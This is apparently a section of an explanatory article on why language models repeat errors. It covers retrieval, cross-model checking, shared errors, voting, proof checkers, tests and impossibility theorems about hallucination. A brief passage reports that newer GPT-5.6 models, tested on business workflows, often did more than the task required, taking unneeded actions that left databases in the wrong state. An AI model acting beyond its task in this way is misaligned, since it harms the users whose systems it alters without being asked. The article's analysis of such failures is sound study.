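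The wrong dose was more persistent across the models as a whole. Japanese doctors use a lower dose of t-PA than Western doctors, and two of the nine models in each round gave the Western dose. All other critical mistakes combined fell from 12 to one. The likely cause resembles that of repeated myths. Most medical text that a model learns from probably gives the Western dose, which is correct in most places but wrong in a Japanese hospital. Seven of the nine newer models avoided the error, so it isn't inevitable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no critical mistakes and were the only models to meet the study's safety threshold.

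### Newer versions that do worse

Neither medical study shows how reliably a model repeats an error. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, ran each of ten models 100 times on the same task, which was to find flaws in 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, and it can be ambiguous, incomplete or unnecessary, for example. Three evaluators had agreed on the list of flaws beforehand. The median share that each model found was:

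| OpenAI | Flaws found | Anthropic | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% |

Anthropic's models improved fairly steadily at finding flaws, but no later OpenAI model matched GPT-5. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms about as often (25%) as GPT-5 (24%), so the newer OpenAI models weren't simply more cautious. GPT-5 again found the most flaws in a second set of 20 requirements, written by students.

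Claude Opus 4.7 missed an unnecessary requirement in every one of 100 runs. The researchers present this as a complete inability to detect such flaws, but the published rates imply that the answer key contained only one. The model therefore repeated a single error, and it might recognize other unnecessary requirements. The evidence is stronger for requirements that misrepresent the need behind them, because the answer key apparently contained nine and the model typically missed eight.

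Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made only a modest difference in GPT-5.4, which suggests that most of the misses aren't due to random sampling. But some may be reasonable disagreements with the evaluators, since whether a requirement is necessary is partly a matter of judgment.

A new version can also fail reliably where the old one reliably succeeded. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a test on 711 business workflows in which the model had to leave a database in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four percentage points below GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra seven to nine points below, although both beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of this kind. In the workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two thirds of the failures involved unneeded actions or a wrong value in the database. The new models usually found the right information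 but then did more than the task required. Toloka sells AI evaluation services and keeps the workflows private, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

### Counting letters after "strawberry"

In 2024, many people mocked ChatGPT for saying that "strawberry" has two Rs. That September, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry internally, which could count all three. A model can get this right by spelling the word out and counting, which works for any word, or by remembering the answer, which by then was widely available online.

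The next famous failure suggests that at least one later model did not consistently use a general method for counting letters. In August 2025, users found that the newly released GPT-5 counted three Bs in "blueberry", which has two. The model apparently made this mistake when it answered without reasoning first. It may have carried the answer over from the better-known question about the Rs in "strawberry", where three is correct, though nobody seems to have traced the cause.

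A correct count of the Rs in "strawberry" is no longer evidence that a model has become better at counting letters, because it may have memorized the answer. Misspelling the word helps to test this. "Strawberrry" has four Rs, so a model that has only memorized the famous answer will answer three. Larger sets of unfamiliar words are a more thorough test. The letter-counting results from Larni and colleagues suggest that the improvement is partly general, although the open models they tested still often failed on words made of many tokens. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which probably do better.

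## What retrieval, other models and formal checks catch

Users can check a model's answers against something outside it, such as documents, a second model, or a program that checks a proof or runs code. These checks can catch errors that the model repeats every time, which asking it again can't do. Each check also misses some kinds of error.

### Documents in the prompt

A retrieval system turns the user's question into a search query and copies passages from the best-matching pages into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model always names Edwin Marsh as the designer of the Calder Street Library, as in the earlier example. If a retrieved passage names Ruth Ellery, "Ruth" becomes much more likely as the next token, and the model may name Ellery on every run instead.

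Retrieval can correct errors that rewording can't, because it supplies facts the model may never have learned. In tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, outside sources fixed some confabulations. They also worked better on Xu's "delusions" than asking the model to reconsider.

The search can miss the relevant page, but errors also occur when it finds the right one. The model can misread the passage or cite it for a detail it doesn't contain. It can also favor what it learned in training, so a popular myth could override a passage that contradicts it, as remembered answers did with the altered riddles. If the passage itself is false, the model may rely on it anyway, as Llama did with the false facts in Slocum and colleagues' prompts. Training a model to rely more on its documents would reduce errors from remembered myths but increase errors from false passages.

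In an early study, legal research tools with retrieval, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time, although their sellers advertised them as "hallucination-free" (cited in Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*).

On short factual questions, newer models with search score close to the highest accuracy a test can measure. GPT-5 Thinking with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026, *HalluHard*).

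OpenAI also checked each claim in long answers from GPT-5 Thinking. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, 3.7% of the model's claims were wrong without search and 1.0% with search, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On two sets of questions about well-documented topics, the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8% with search.

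Error rates were higher on prompts from real ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* lists 4.5% of claims as wrong for GPT-5 Thinking and 12.7% for o3, its predecessor according to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5*. Both models could search the web, so search access alone doesn't determine the error rate.

### Real sources for unsupported claims

Search helps less when a model has to write detailed answers and cite a source for each claim. Fan and colleagues tested this with questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions after each. In the first three areas, a program extracted claims from the answers and fetched the full text of the cited sources. A claim failed if its source did not exist as described or did not support it. A programming answer failed if it contained an invented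 package or function.

Turning on search lowered the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The results for research papers show which failures disappeared. The third column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Wrong or invented source | Real source that doesn't support the claim | All failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
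| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but for GPT-5.2, the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so a model could find the right paper without reading it. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, which probably explains some of its advantage.

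Readers may find false claims about a real paper harder to notice than invented titles. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

The failure rates overstate how many statements are false, because a true claim also fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. The checking program was also imperfect, agreeing with human reviewers on 88% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 93% agreement between the two reviewers. Search didn't help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

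A web search can also appear to confirm something false. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a test in which models recommended "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) after being told to verify every name first. Even with web search, 49.4% of the distinct names Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended did not exist, compared with 51.4% for GLM-4.5-Air and 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. A plausible skill name is often an ordinary phrase, so a search finds pages containing it whether or not the skill exists. Looking the name up in a list of real skills would be a better check.

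### When a second model agrees

A second model can check a claim without any documents, but the check fails if both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

To calculate how often this happens, take a set of false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$. The rate of false agreement, $FA$, is the average of $E_1E_2$, because that product is 1 only when both models are wrong. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

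$$FA = p_1p_2 + \text{Cov}(E_1, E_2)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and both models are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the first model makes every error that the second makes, both are wrong 5% of the time. The error rates alone therefore don't determine how much protection the second model gives.

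The table applies the formula to a first model with an error rate of 10%. The correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using one of their methods.

| Second model's error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 3% | 0.36 | 2.1% |
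| 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% |

Choosing a second model from another family lowers false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. A more accurate model from the same family, with an error rate of 3%, lowers it slightly more. If the model from another family has an error rate of 8%, the benefit disappears.

Mixing model families also had little measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across with another. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

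Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, and those two models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families still lowered the correlation, but it lowered false agreement by at most one percentage point. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. The models were tested with reasoning turned off, so models that reason before judging a claim might catch more errors.

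The same paper describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two models each judge the claim "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the question sets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and this method could prove an error in at least 2% to 11%. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they consistently held a false belief.

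### Why estimates of shared errors differ

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no link between them is publicly known.

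More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. Wrong answer keys may explain some of this. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer appear to share an error.

Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of models that are less accurate than the grader.

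Manrique and colleagues found an even higher figure when they gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. On questions that some models missed, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, questions that only one model missed would raise it, because each would count as 100% agreement.

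Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found little overlap between the errors that different models repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. These figures are compatible because they are shares of different things.

| Study | Format | Percentage of what | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Four options | Questions that both models got wrong | 60% |
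| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Wrong answers to the same question | 87% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false | All false claims | 8% to 10% |
| Tan and colleagues | Free text | Questions on which one model repeats an error | 9.6% |

Suppose a smaller model makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a larger model gets 50 of those questions wrong. On 20 of the 50, the larger model gives the same wrong answer as the smaller one, and on 10 of those 20 it repeats that answer in all sixteen samples. By Tan's measure, the overlap is 10 out of 100, or 10%. By the measure of Kim, Garg and colleagues, it is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

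Llama 3.1 70B was much larger than Qwen2.5 14B and could presumably answer many questions that Qwen couldn't. The errors of two equally strong models might overlap more. The answer format also affects overlap, because two models that both miss a question with four options have only three wrong answers to choose from, far fewer than in free text.

Models can still share errors in free text if the prompt suggests the mistake. *Refusing the Impossible* covers 270 coding prompts, many of which ask for something that doesn't exist. Eleven of the prompts misled all 17 models, and only ten misled none. Tan's low figure for one pair of models from 2024 therefore isn't good evidence that two current models would make different mistakes.

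### The limits of voting

Manrique and colleagues also combined their 15 models in a majority vote. It scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models picked randomly among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{15}$). The figure therefore isn't evidence that any model knew the answer to a given question, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer even though voting fails to find it.

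*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studies how often every model fails on the same question, a rate written as $\beta$. Any method that picks one of the models' answers can be right at most $1 - \beta$ of the time. All 67 models tested on 330 mathematics problems failed on the same 17, so $\beta$ was 5.2% and no vote could have scored above 94.8%. All 18 models tested on 63 difficult programming problems failed on the same five.

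Comparing models in pairs doesn't reveal this limit. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares 10 of those errors. The errors could still overlap in two ways:

| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | Highest possible score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 questions | 0 | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Case B | 0 | 30 questions | 0 | 100% | 70% |

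The last column assumes that models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer. Compared with the 80% each model scores alone, voting helps in case A and hurts in case B, even though case B has the higher limit. A low $\beta$ leaves room for improvement, but the user still needs a way to tell which model is right.

The answer format also changes $\beta$. On 79 science questions with answer options, at least one of Chen's models was always right. Without the options, there were 10 that every model failed. With options, some models can be right by luck. If 50 models guess among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. Answer options therefore make it rarer for every model to fail, but they also make the models that do fail more likely to agree.

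Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separated these effects by measuring how often two models fail together and how often they then give the same wrong answer. They also estimated how differently models write by testing how well their responses to unrelated prompts compress together. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

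Chen's results also favor combining models of similar ability. On a difficult test, three-model votes scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best model in the group, because weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When the models had similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

### Juries and shared conventions

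In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve every problem once, without seeing each other's work. In one test, one of the models, Qwen3-235B, separately generated twelve answers to each problem, and Liu used the four models' answers to choose among the twelve. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking Qwen's most common answer and 30.0% for having a single model rate the answers.

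In mathematics, agreement was a very reliable sign of correctness. All four models agreed on 85% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and 99.5% of those answers were right. The simple four-model vote scored 95.6% overall, slightly above the limit that Chen calculated for any method of choosing among the answers of 67 models on problems from the same set. Chen used only 330 of the problems, which may have been harder, and some of the 17 that all 67 models failed may have been graded wrongly.

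On 198 graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. The four models were unanimously wrong on six questions. Liu examined all six and found that two answers were actually correct but in a format that the grading program didn't recognize. Liu traces the other four to conventions or assumptions that all the models shared:

- They gave a chemical energy per mole, but the reference answer was per gram.
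- They linked an absorption line to its best-known source, hydrogen's 21-centimeter line, but the reference answer was the cold atomic gas between stars.
- They made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- They identified the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The first is a mild error at most, since Liu describes the two values as the same quantity in different units. The scores are also strangely low. The four-model vote got 36.9% right, whereas Chen's best model got 77% on questions from the same set without answer options. Liu's grading program may have marked many correct answers wrong, so the true rate of unanimous errors is uncertain. The examples still show how independent attempts can lead to the same mistake, which another model following the same convention wouldn't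 expose.

### Checking a proof

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. Someone first states the theorem in a formal language, and a model can then write the proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small program called the kernel checks the proof.

For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers, $2j$ and $2k$, is even must provide a whole number whose double is their sum. If the model provides $j + k$, the checker can confirm that $2j + 2k = 2(j + k)$. If it provides $jk$, that step fails regardless of the model's confidence.

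A formal proof checker rejects an invalid step however often the model repeats it. If a model makes the same invalid step in sixteen attempts, the checker rejects all sixteen, whereas a vote would accept the answer unanimously. The checker can also identify a rare valid proof among many failed attempts. If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 60 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If every attempt fails, the checker rejects them all, so the user doesn't receive a false proof.

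But the checker can't tell whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account balance fall below zero. Someone represents the balance $a$ and the withdrawal $b$ as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and states the theorem as

$$a - b \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b$$

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $2 - 3 = 0$ and the theorem is true. A model can prove it correctly and the bank's software may still allow an overdraft, because the theorem doesn't describe real withdrawals.

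A theorem can also be true only because nothing can satisfy its assumptions. "Every natural number below zero equals seven" has a valid proof, since there are no natural numbers below zero. The same problem is harder to notice in a long theorem, where two of the assumptions may contradict each other.

If a model also translates the theorem into formal language, it could make the same translation error every time, and the checker would accept a valid proof of each wrong version. People therefore still need to check the formal statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Trying a few values in the statement helps. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the bank would see that Lean calculates a balance of 0 instead of −1.

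### Testing a program

A program test runs the code on a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. If the test passes, the code gives the correct output for that input under the same conditions, but it can still fail on other inputs.

Suppose a model writes a program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program passes tests on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The mistake affects three years in every 400. A test on 100 random years would miss it about 47% of the time ($0.9925^{100}$), so someone who knows the rule should test 1900 deliberately.

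If the model writes the tests too, it may make the same mistake in both. If a test treats 1900 as a leap year, a program with the same error would pass and a correct one would fail. Tests written by another model help only if that model doesn't share the misunderstanding.

A tester can also have several models write the same program independently and compare the programs' outputs without knowing which are right. When all the programs in Liu's experiment behaved identically on a set of inputs, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when their behavior differed. About one in twenty unanimous results still failed, and some that passed may have contained errors that the separate tests didn't cover.

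Running code also exposes many invented functions and settings. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model adding an "ignore_comments" setting to a Python function that doesn't accept it. Python reports an error when it reaches that line, but a test that never runs the line won't catch it.

Looking up package names in the official registry can also miss errors, because it won't catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Churilov found at least one invented package in 2.2% to 3.4% of responses, depending on the model.

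## What the impossibility proofs show and what they leave open

Every check described so far misses some errors, and several papers claim to prove that no method could prevent them all. Much of the disagreement between these papers comes from their different definitions of an error.

### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a function that takes in a text and, after a finite number of steps, returns a definite text. The truth is a second function, $f$, that gives the one correct output for every input. The model is trained on examples from $f$ one at a time and so passes through a series of states (untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on). It "hallucinates" with respect to $f$ if every one of these states is wrong on at least one input, meaning that no finite amount of this training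 makes it right on all inputs.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument starts with an endless table that has a row for every state of every model under consideration and a column for every possible question. The corner shown below uses invented numbers as answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
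|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| State 2 | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| State 3 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth, first version | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Truth, second version | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The first version of the truth adds one to each number on the diagonal, which makes state 1 wrong about question 1, state 2 wrong about question 2, and so on. Each state in the table is right about the other two questions, so this version guarantees only one error per state.

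In the second version, the correct answer to question $k$ is one more than the largest of the first $k$ states' answers. State 1 is now wrong about every question, state 2 is wrong about every question from the second onward, and every state makes infinitely many errors. More training doesn't help, because state $k$ has been trained on at most the first $k-1$ questions, so its answer to question $k$ is fixed before the correct answer is.

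The argument applies to any list of programs that always finish, however they work. It therefore also covers larger models, groups of models that vote and models that check their own answers. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. They exempt systems that get facts from sources other than training examples, for instance by searching a database.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its proof defines the truth after the model is fixed. For each model there is some truth that the model gets wrong, but a computer can calculate that truth by running the listed states and adding one. A program that does this answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't identify any question that all programs must get wrong. It also doesn't show that the facts of the actual world are among the truths that a given model gets wrong. Xu, Jain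 and Kankanhalli apply the theorem to the actual world by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, which is hard to accept for a truth built to contradict the model.

Bowen Xu makes this objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) with an imaginary tester. The tester asks for 1 + 1, and the model answers 2. The tester says the answer is 3 and retrains the model. When the model then answers 3, the tester says the answer is 4. The model is always wrong because the tester keeps changing the answer, so we can learn little about the model from its errors.

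The 2024 paper also contains a positive result that people cite less often. For any list of computable truths that a program can generate, some model can learn each truth on the list from finitely many examples and then make no errors.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also tested their ideas by asking five models from 2023 and 2024 to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length must eventually fail. All five models failed at seven letters. But a computer can easily list the 128 strings of that length, so the failures must have had some other cause. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorems don't explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach. Wrong birthdays, invented packages and miscounted letters are errors of that kind.

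### Whether the argument covers people

Someone who must answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?" will be wrong either way. An observer who knows what the person will say can answer correctly, so a correct answer exists, but the person being asked can't give it. The diagonal argument similarly makes the correct answer depend on what the model says.

If a computer could simulate a person's answers, the theorem would apply to that person unchanged. Philosophers dispute whether a computer could, but the same construction works for any list of ways to answer questions, computable or not. It gives a set of correct answers that differs from each of them on at least one question. Computability only ensures that a program could calculate those correct answers. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that models are less reliable than people, and it doesn't show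 that a pharmacist can't learn the correct dose of a drug.

### Programs that may never stop

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) argues that every stage of building and using a model, from collecting training data to checking facts, has a nonzero probability of producing a hallucination. The argument relies partly on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

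Banerjee and colleagues argue that because a model can't determine where its own output will stop, it could produce any sequence of tokens, including false and contradictory ones. That conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a program could print the letter "a" repeatedly until it finds a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture. People may not know whether it will stop, but it will never print "b". Commercial models also have a maximum output length, so they always stop.

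A simpler reason a model could produce any sequence is that every token has a nonzero probability when a program samples from all of the model's tokens. But a nonzero probability can be one in $10^{30}$, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

The paper's argument about retrieving facts has a gap that is easy to repair. It represents a model retrieving a fact as a program that should accept one string, the right answer, and reject all others. It then claims that a checker for this property could also decide whether any program accepts a given string $x$, which is known to be impossible. But a program that accepts $x$ might also accept other strings, and the proof ignores this case. The fix is to first modify the program so that it rejects everything except $x$. The repaired result still only rules out a method that can check every possible program. A particular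 program can be correct, and someone may be able to prove that it is.

In their argument about training data, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that outputs the statement that some true facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, it is a hallucination, and if it is true, they still count it as one because nothing in the training data can verify it. By this definition, a model hallucinates even when it correctly states that its training data is incomplete.

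The halting problem supports a better argument. Suppose a model is given any program and must answer whether it halts. The right answers are mathematical facts, so nobody has chosen them to contradict the model. A computable model that always answers yes or no must get infinitely many cases wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a developer could add a list of corrections and obtain a perfect halting checker, which can't exist. But a model could instead run each program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise output "I don't know". That model would never give a wrong answer, although it would leave many questions unanswered.

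### Four properties that can conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks whether the parts of a single model can combine their knowledge into an ideal answer. The paper treats parts such as attention heads, which select relevant information from earlier tokens, as bidders in an auction. Each has some private knowledge and receives credits or charges for its influence on the answer. An ideal system would have four properties:

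- **Truthfulness:** each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
- **Conservation:** the credits and charges add up to zero, which is meant to prevent confidence that the parts' knowledge doesn't justify.
- **Participation:** no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- **Optimality:** the system gives the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

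The revised main theorem rules out a system with all four properties only when the knowledge of the system's parts is "contested". In the simplest case, this means that all the parts hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it.

The proof starts from a known theorem in economics, by Green and Laffont, which fixes most of each part's charge if the system is truthful and optimal. The remaining amount, $h$, can depend on what the other parts report but not on the part's own report. Take two parts that know the same fact, which is worth 1 to the answer if at least one of them reports it. Write 1 for reporting the fact and 0 for withholding it. Leaving out a constant, the account balances only if

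$$\begin{aligned} h_1(1) + h_2(1) &= 1 \\ h_1(0) + h_2(1) &= 1 \\ h_1(1) + h_2(0) &= 1 \\ h_1(0) + h_2(0) &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines together contain the same four terms as the two middle lines, but they add up to 1 while the middle lines add up to 2, so no choice of amounts satisfies all four lines. If each part instead contains a different fact with a value of 1, the right-hand sides are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Both sums are then 2, and all four lines can be satisfied.

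Conservation seems the easiest property to give up. In a real auction, an imbalance means that somebody has to supply or absorb money, but nothing comparable happens in a language model. Karpowicz also proves that strict conservation fails whenever reasoning makes substantial new conclusions accessible, and calls conservation "the wrong lever for safety". Giving up participation wouldn't help, because the proof shows that the other three properties conflict without it. Weakening truthfulness would help, because economists have known since 1979 how to make the payments balance if honest reporting has to be the best choice only on average.

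Giving up some optimality may also do little harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about their outcome. An answer could state just that. Karpowicz lists this answer as a compromise because users may find it less satisfying than an invented agreement, but it is the best answer for anyone who wants the facts.

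The theorem also doesn't show that a model's answer is false. Karpowicz says that the excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. A second version of the result, about averages of forecasts, makes this easier to see. Suppose one part gives the next token a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, so that their average is 70%. Under the usual logarithmic scoring, the penalty for the average forecast is 0.357 ($-\ln 0.7$), while the penalties for the two separate forecasts average 0.399. Karpowicz counts the difference as excess confidence, even though 70% is less confident than one of the two forecasts. The difference appears whether or not the token belongs to a true statement.

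A third version applies to a simplified form of the transformer, the network design that most language models use. In this version the gap is always positive, but its size depends on how an analyst divides the network into parts. Dividing it differently doesn't change the model's output, so the gap can't show which answers are wrong.

### Infinitely many errors that users almost never see

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and ask how often a user would meet one. They allow each question $s$ a whole set of acceptable answers, $F(s)$. If users' questions $S$ are random draws from a distribution $\mu$, the hallucination probability of a model $h$ is

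$$\text{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F(S)\big)$$

They prove that there is a training method that can push this probability below any target $\varepsilon > 0$. With enough data, it succeeds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta > 0$. The result holds whatever the acceptable answers are, provided that every question has at least one. It requires that

- the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions;
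- every training answer is acceptable;
- there are enough training examples.

The number of examples needed depends on the distribution. A developer who wants to set this number in advance also needs a guarantee that very long questions are rare.

The training method in the proof is rote memorization. The program stores each training question with its answer and returns empty text for any other question. Questions above some length are too rare to matter, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough examples the program has seen nearly all the questions that people are likely to ask.

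This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users see an error only about once in a million questions ($1/2^{20}$).

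Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many questions, whereas Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli needed different truths for different models. No program can calculate this truth, because that program would itself be a model that makes no errors. The positive theorem still applies, because a model can memorize answers without a way to calculate them.

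The proof's weak point is the amount of data it needs. Suppose questions are written in a 27-character alphabet and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. To get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% certainty, the proof's formula requires about $10^{34}$ examples. A cleverer method can't avoid such numbers in the worst case, because for any method with too little data, there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the expected error rate is at least one half.

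Suzuki and colleagues stress that real training doesn't need this much data, because a model can exploit regularities in language that their theorem leaves out. They conclude from the theorem that if a real model often hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithms, including limits on computation, and not the diagonal argument. This convincingly answers the claim that hallucination is innately inevitable, but it doesn't show that a developer can get the error rate close to zero with existing data and computers.

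They also argue that people can ignore errors of arbitrarily small probability, as engineers do in information theory when they design data compression that fails very rarely. That is reasonable when questions arrive at random, but less so when someone is looking for failures, like an attacker who searches for package names that models invent. Even if a model has a systematic error on only one question in a million, everyone who asks that question gets the wrong answer.

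### New cases and an open world

Bowen Xu agrees that errors can become rare when users' questions resemble the training data, but argues that a generally intelligent system can't count on this. Under the paper's Open World assumption, a system has to deal with unlimited space, time and kinds of task, and the future may not resemble the past. The paper uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and concludes that it always will, until the farmer kills it.

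Xu distinguishes three sources of error. The first is change in the world. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, which Xu doesn't count as hallucination. The second is false memorization, in which the output contradicts the training data. A developer can in principle correct all such errors, because the training data are finite. The third is false generalization, in which the model applies what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu considers this kind inevitable, since no finite experience guarantees that a generalization will hold.

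A model could avoid false generalization by saying "I don't know" to every new question, but then it wouldn't generalize at all. In Xu's example, people would expect a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that $x \times 2 = x + x$ to work out 1 × 2. Adding a second model to detect errors doesn't solve the problem either, because the detector also has to generalize to new cases.

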